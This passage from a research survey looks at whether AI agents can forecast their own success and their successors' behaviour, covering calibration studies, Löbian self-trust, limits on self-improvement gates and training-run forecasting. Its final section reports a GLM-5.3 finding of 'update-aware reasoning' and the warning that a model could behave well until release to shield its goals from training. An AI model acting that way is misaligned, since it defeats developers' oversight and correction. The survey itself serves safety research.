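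Kaddour and colleagues also had copies of each model watch attempts in progress. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success was 58% a quarter of the way through an attempt and 17% three quarters of the way through, which was below the model's real success rate. The forecasts fell by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts. Barkan and colleagues had seen Claude Sonnet's confidence rise, but they asked the model doing the work, not a separate copy. In both studies, the extra information often changed the forecasts without making them more reliable.

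In a test with 25 tasks, Gemini ranked GPT's solutions as well as GPT did, with an AUROC of 0.55 for both. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good, but the result shows no sign of privileged access. Stronger models have appeared since both studies and may forecast better.

### Ranking tasks and ranking attempts

Training on real outcomes can improve an agent's forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence that it would succeed at every step of a task in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The model attempted each training task six times. Each step earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of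 success.

Hathidara tested four versions of this training on new tasks. Among the first three steps of all attempts, the most confident 10% came from successful attempts 56–66% of the time, up from 49% before training. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

An agent can get a high AUROC without being able to tell whether a particular attempt is going well. Suppose it succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten attempts at a hard task. If it always states 90% confidence on the easy task and 10% on the hard one, its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within each task, its confidence never varies, so its AUROC is 0.5.

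Hathidara therefore measured the two abilities separately, using the first three steps of each attempt.

| Comparison | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| All successful and failed attempts | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Different tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

Training mainly helped the agent recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not clearly improve the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In another text game, TextWorld, that ability did improve in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared when Hathidara measured whole attempts.

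In emulation terms, ranking tasks means predicting how the simulator's average output changes with its input. An outside emulator could learn this from a record of which tasks the agent had solved. Ranking attempts at the same task means predicting how random variation will affect each output when the input stays fixed, which requires information about the particular run. Ranking attempts is therefore a natural test of whether an agent has privileged access to its chances of success, but training did little to improve this ranking.

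### Which emulation practices have researchers tried?

Several of these studies already use held-out tests. Binder and colleagues held out whole datasets, and Hathidara held out tasks. In the contract experiment, the models received their past results but were not retrained, which is a weaker form of learning from outcomes. Only some of them adjusted.

Recalibration replaces an agent's stated confidence with the success rate usually observed at that confidence. If an agent succeeds on 35% of the tasks for which it forecasts about 75%, a forecast of 75% becomes 35%. Kaddour and colleagues did this by fitting an S-shaped curve to GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts. This reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas asking the model to look for bugs reduced it only to 0.30.

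Recalibration corrects overconfidence but doesn't change how the forecasts rank tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts after an attempt had an AUROC of only 0.58, so most of them would lie close to its 35% success rate once corrected. As with conformal prediction, the correction holds only for tasks like those used to fit it.

Hathidara compared the trained agent's confidence with a simple baseline that looks only at how many steps have passed and gives earlier steps higher scores. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so late steps mostly belong to failures. Over whole attempts, the baseline ranked steps at least as well as the agent did, though it was no better than chance in the first three steps. The average gap between the agent's confidence and its success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this drop came from the agent learning that most steps belong to failed attempts.

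An emulator builder would also compare the agent with an outside predictor that had the same training outcomes and computing budget. Levy and colleagues came close to this comparison with their Behavior Forecasters, which predicted the small model OLMo better than OLMo predicted itself. But the forecasters had trained on labelled outcomes and OLMo had not. A fairer test would train the agent, a nearly identical model and a simple statistical model on the same outcomes, then compare their forecasts on new tasks.

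The developer could use both by giving the agent's stated confidence to the outside emulator as another input, alongside the type of task and its length. If this reduced the emulator's error on held-out tasks, the agent's confidence would contain information that the emulator lacked. The developer could then check whether the improvement was worth the computation needed to ask the agent, or whether that computation would help more if used for extra runs.

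## Can an agent predict its successor?

An agent can sometimes predict how well its successor will perform overall, especially if it has early results from the successor or full results from similar systems. It usually cannot predict the successor's individual actions, because a successor worth building will find actions that the agent would have missed. Before the successor exists, the agent has no runs of it to learn from, so it has to rely on a proof about the successor's design or on evidence from smaller and earlier systems.

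### Trusting a successor without knowing its moves

When the chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, its programmers did not know which moves it would make. *Vingean reflection*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that they still had good reason to run it, because they understood how it searched through possible moves and so could be confident that it would try to win and reason well about how.

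In *Vingean reflection*, an agent reasons about its successors by making general claims, such as "whatever my successor does, it will first have checked that the action is safe", instead of specific ones, such as "my successor will sell the house". The term comes from a 2015 report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares and refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

An agent that cannot establish this kind of trust may prefer not to build a successor. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI system that could improve itself has the same well-known reasons to fear more capable AI systems as people do.

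### The Löbian obstacle

A mathematical proof would give an agent the most exact grounds for trusting its successor, but an agent has difficulty proving that its successor's proofs are reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) and named it the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use a cautious agent to explain the obstacle. The agent has a default action for every situation, which might be to do nothing. A part of the agent called the *suggester* looks for a better action and must supply a proof that its suggestion is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid. If the proof system proves only true statements, the agent never does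 worse than its default.

Suppose the agent now considers replacing itself with a successor that works in the same way. It would like to approve the replacement with this argument:

1. The successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof that the new action is at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, the successor will do at least as well as its default.

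The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. But if the successor uses the same proof system as the agent, step 2 requires that system to prove its own reliability. This includes proving that it never proves 0 = 1, which means proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can do that.

Löb's theorem is more general. If the system can prove "if a proof of S exists, then S is true", then it can prove S. An agent that adopted step 2 as an axiom for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that its default is the worst possible action. Without the axiom, the agent cannot use the argument to approve even an obviously safe replacement.

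If an agent could work out its successor's actions in advance, it could check each one directly and would not need to trust the successor's proofs in general. The obstacle arises because the agent has to approve actions it has not yet seen.

### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust can also make an agent put off a task forever. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation. The agent reasons that waiting is fine, because its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that it will still get pressed later. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

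An agent that uses standard set theory, without the axiom of trust, avoids this mistake. It cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to allow more trust than this without bringing back the paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. One uses a stack of proof systems. The lowest is standard set theory, and each system above it assumes that everything the system below proves is true. An agent that starts seven levels up can approve a successor that uses level six, but the seventh successor uses the lowest system and cannot approve another.

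The more promising solution uses an endless series of systems in which each one trusts the next, so the agent can approve any number of replacements. The trust covers only claims that observation would eventually refute if they were false, such as "the AI never destroys the world". No amount of waiting can refute "someone will eventually press the button", so the trust doesn't cover that claim and the agent can't use it to justify waiting.

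An agent could also use probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time. But Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system had almost exactly the same procrastination problem. A logical inductor's trust in its own later beliefs does not extend to a different program that it builds.

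All these proofs assume that the successor's code states how it makes decisions. An agent that plans to train a neural network as its successor would have little to base a proof on, because the network's weights do not contain this information in any readable form.

### Can an automated test pick out real improvements?

Developers who let an AI system modify itself usually rely on tests. The system proposes a new version, and an automated *gate*, such as a test suite or a second model that reviews the work, accepts or rejects it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

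The proof uses the same trick as Lloyd's contrary decider. Suppose a program counts as good if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and the current agent outputs 0. A candidate successor can include a copy of the gate and use it to work out the gate's decision about the candidate itself. The candidate then does the opposite of what the decision implies:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better.
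- If the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

Moser and colleagues show that several ways of weakening the task do not help. A gate that decides partly at random cannot keep its chance of error below one third in every case. A search that only has to find one improvement among an agent's proposals can also fail. Hiding the gate's code makes the contrary candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. They also published a computer-checked version of the main proofs.

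The theorem covers only gates that must avoid both kinds of mistake. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad successor. A more useful gate requires a proof that each new version is better, as in the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. If the proof system is sound, this gate never accepts a version that isn't better, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

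Time limits remove the contradiction. If the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and scores each by what it does within T steps, the gate can run them all. This takes the gate longer than T steps, so a candidate that tried to run the gate inside itself would run out of time and score zero.

However, this gate can only guarantee improvement on the timed test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions that get better on such a test while getting worse overall. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

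| Version | Correct within the time limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every change because each new version speeds up one correct answer, even though it also loses another. No version is trying to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

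### Predicting a score instead of an action

A climate emulator predicts a summary of a simulation instead of the whole simulation. Similarly, an agent could predict its successor's score on a set of tasks without predicting what the successor will do on each one. This comparison is an inference, since the emulation literature does not cover successors.

A successor's total score is often easier to predict than its result on each task, because individual surprises partly cancel out. Suppose a successor has a 70% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, independently. The best guess for every task is that the successor will solve it, and that guess will be wrong about 300 times. But the total score will very likely be between 67% and 73%. The range would be wider if many failures shared a cause, such as a broken tool.

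The summary also has to measure what the agent cares about. Deep Blue's programmers wanted it to win, and game results measure that directly. But a successor's score on programming tasks doesn't show whether it will keep the agent's goals. The agent might learn more from how often the successor asks permission before an irreversible step, although that rate is harder to estimate if such steps are rare.

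### Learning from a cheaper version

Scientists often have two versions of the same simulator, such as a detailed one and a coarse one that runs much faster. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, describe a way to combine a few runs of the costly version with many runs of the cheap one, and apply it to two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. *Week 6*, a lecture on *multi-fidelity* modelling, which is the usual name for such methods, presents theirs as the traditional linear model:

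costly(x) = ρ × cheap(x) + δ(x)

ρ measures how much the slow version's output changes when the fast version's output changes, and δ(x) is the remaining difference between their outputs. Statisticians also use δ for the discrepancy between a simulator and the world, but here both outputs come from programs.

Suppose the cheap version has run at five settings and the costly version at two.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
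|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap version | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Costly version | 4 | not run | 5.5 | not run | not run |
| Prediction for the costly version | | 8.5 | | 10 | 7 |

If δ is the same at every setting, the two costly runs give two equations, 2ρ + δ = 4 and 3ρ + δ = 5.5. The solution is ρ = 1.5 and δ = 1, which gives the predictions in the last row. A straight line between the two costly runs would give 4.75 at setting 2, missing the peak that the cheap version shows there.

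Two runs are just enough to fit two unknowns, so they cannot show whether the formula is right. Suppose a third run of the full simulation, at setting 5, returns 7.4 instead of the predicted 7. Then δ is not constant. Kennedy and O'Hagan allow for this by modelling both the fast version and δ as Gaussian processes. The prediction at setting 4 would then probably rise a little, and its error bar would reflect how much δ might vary between runs.

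An agent could treat itself as the low-fidelity simulation and its successor as the high-fidelity one. Each input x would be a type of task, and the outputs would be the two systems' success rates. The agent may already have records of its own success rate on hundreds of types of task. After testing the successor on a few of them, it could estimate ρ and δ and predict the successor's success rates on the rest. It could also use records from several earlier versions, since multi-fidelity models can combine more than one low-fidelity source.

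This would work worst for new abilities. If the agent fails every problem in both algebra and geometry, its own record gives no reason to expect the successor to do better in one than in the other. The successor might solve half the algebra problems and none of the geometry problems, and we could find that out only by testing it.

Before the successor exists, the agent has no runs of it, and nothing in the agent's own record determines ρ or δ. The agent could assume that the next change will resemble the last one, but a new training method could easily make that assumption false. The alternative is to make something close to the successor that takes less computation, such as a smaller model trained in the same way or the successor itself partway through training.

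### What smaller models can predict

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's final loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text, so lower is better. Developers fit the formula to finished training runs of small models and use it to predict the loss of a larger one.

For example, suppose that three models, each ten times the size of the last, finish with losses of 3.5, 3.0 and 2.75. The second improvement is half the first. If the improvements keep halving, a model ten times larger again should finish at about 2.63, and the losses of still larger models will approach 2.5. This prediction is an extrapolation, because it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the largest model anyone has trained.

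Loss is an average over a great deal of text, which helps to make it predictable. A particular ability can change much faster. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row. The chance of completing it depends on the model's accuracy at each step:

| Accuracy per step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the task | 1% | 12% | 36% | 67% |

Small models that get 80% of the steps right would look almost useless at this task, so a developer who recorded only finished tasks would have little warning of what a somewhat better model could do. Measuring accuracy per step would help, but small forecasting errors still compound over many steps. If the forecast accuracy is 95% per step and the true figure is 96%, the chance of completing all 20 steps is 44% instead of the predicted 36%.

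*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent attempts to go beyond predicting loss. A method from 2025 predicts scores on particular tasks from a series of small models, and one from 2026 fits curves to the results of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. Another 2026 method, NCPL, corrects a scaling law using a run's settings. Its skill score was 0.79 when its training data included runs from the same *sweep* as the run being predicted, but fell to 0.28 when Zhao and colleagues held out the whole sweep, a group of runs that differ only in a few chosen settings. A score of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than assuming that a run's last observed value will never change. Much of NCPL's apparent skill therefore came from interpolating between very similar runs.

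### Predicting the rest of a training run

Zhao and colleagues' own test, Tea Leaves, measures how well a forecaster can predict a model already in training. They collected 682 real training runs and gave each forecaster the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code. The forecaster then predicted the run's progress at eight later points. The table shows skill scores for the best language model and the best *curve fitter*, a method that uses only the numbers in the curve.

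| What the forecasters predicted | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in controlled runs | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Results of reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Results of runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A skill of 0.66 means that the typical error was 34% of the error from repeating the last value. On loss curves, the language model barely beat a method that used no information about the experiment. Its lead was larger on rewards, which are closer to what an agent would need to predict about its successor, such as how many maths problems it will solve. But even the best reward forecasts had more than half the error of repeating the last value.

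No method reliably warned of failures. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 healthy ones. When 2% of the training budget remained before a failure, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When 10% remained, they did so 61–67% of the time. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, a simple statistical model caught 41% of the failures and the language models caught 36%. One other monitor did better, but it used the measurement that had defined many of the failures.

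Giving the models results from related runs helped much more than giving them tools. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the full curves of the three most similar runs from other sweeps, which reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. The gain was larger when the database contained closer matches. Letting the models run code and search the literature cost 2–18 times as much and changed their skill by at most 0.11.

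This result fits the multi-fidelity approach, with finished runs of similar systems serving as the low-fidelity version. The forecaster does not have to be a language model. A statistical curve fitter given the same three runs scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Language models may have an advantage when a planned change has not yet affected the loss curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network after the first 20% of training. From a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. However, all 36 pairs tested the same code change, so assuming only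 that freezing this part is harmful would also have given the right answer for every pair.

Forecasts can be useful without being very accurate. In each of ten language-model pretraining sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run to continue. On average, the chosen run finished almost as well as the best run in its sweep, and this approach used about two thirds less computation than training every run to the end. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, choosing runs by its forecasts worked no better than keeping the runs that were already ahead.

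The runs came from open projects, so GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were not predicting their own successors. The forecasters gave ranges as well as single predictions, but the main comparison scored only the middle of each range. It therefore measures how far off the forecasts were, but not whether the ranges were the right width.

### Choosing an agent by its descendants

A system that improves itself repeatedly has to predict more than its next version, because an agent that scores well now may be hard to improve, while a weaker one may lead to better successors.

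The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that modifies coding agents, chooses which agent to modify next by estimating how well each agent's whole line of descendants will perform. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes it as one of several systems that replace the original Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates.

A simplified example shows how this can change the choice:

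| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own success rate | 50% | 42% |
| Tasks its descendants have solved so far | 90 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Descendants' success rate | 45% | 55% |

A system that used only current scores would modify agent A, while one that used descendants' scores would choose agent B, because changes to B have usually improved it. In emulation terms, the existing descendants are the completed simulation runs, and the system uses them to predict a summary of future runs. It can do this only after building and testing some descendants, so it has little evidence about a newly created agent.

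The estimate is also only as good as the tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current self-improving systems still depend on outside benchmarks and that their gains tend to level off. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in an early example, the 1980s program EURISKO, which could rewrite its own problem-solving rules but relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules. A line of agents with rising benchmark scores could also be getting worse in ways the benchmark does not measure, like the series of versions Moser and colleagues constructed.

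### When the prediction changes the successor

Predictions about the runs in Tea Leaves did not affect how those runs continued, but a model that reasons about its successors during its own training can change what they become.

While reading records of standard tests, the safety lab Apollo Research found that GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally considered how its actions might affect future models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In some cases it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tests did not mention training or future models. Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's efforts to earn rewards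 during reinforcement learning.

These examples show that a model can think about its successors, but not that it predicts them accurately. Even if a prediction would have been accurate, the model's reaction to it could make it false. Suppose a model expects its successor to take forbidden shortcuts because it is about to take one itself and training will reward the shortcut. If the model then decides not to take it, training has nothing to reinforce, and the prediction is probably false. The agent that checks its work after reading a forecast of its errors can also make the forecast wrong, but here the reaction changes the next system as well as the current one.

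Predicting the result of each action separately would avoid this, as it does for checked and unchecked work. Each training run shows the result of only one choice, but developers could check both predictions by training two copies from the same point, one that takes the shortcut and one that doesn't.

Update-aware reasoning also makes it harder for developers to predict a successor. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those goals from training, by behaving well until release and then pursuing them. An emulator fitted to that model's training records would predict good behaviour, and more records of the same kind would only make it more confident. Højmark and Newman therefore recommend looking for such reasoning throughout training, instead of only testing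 the finished model.
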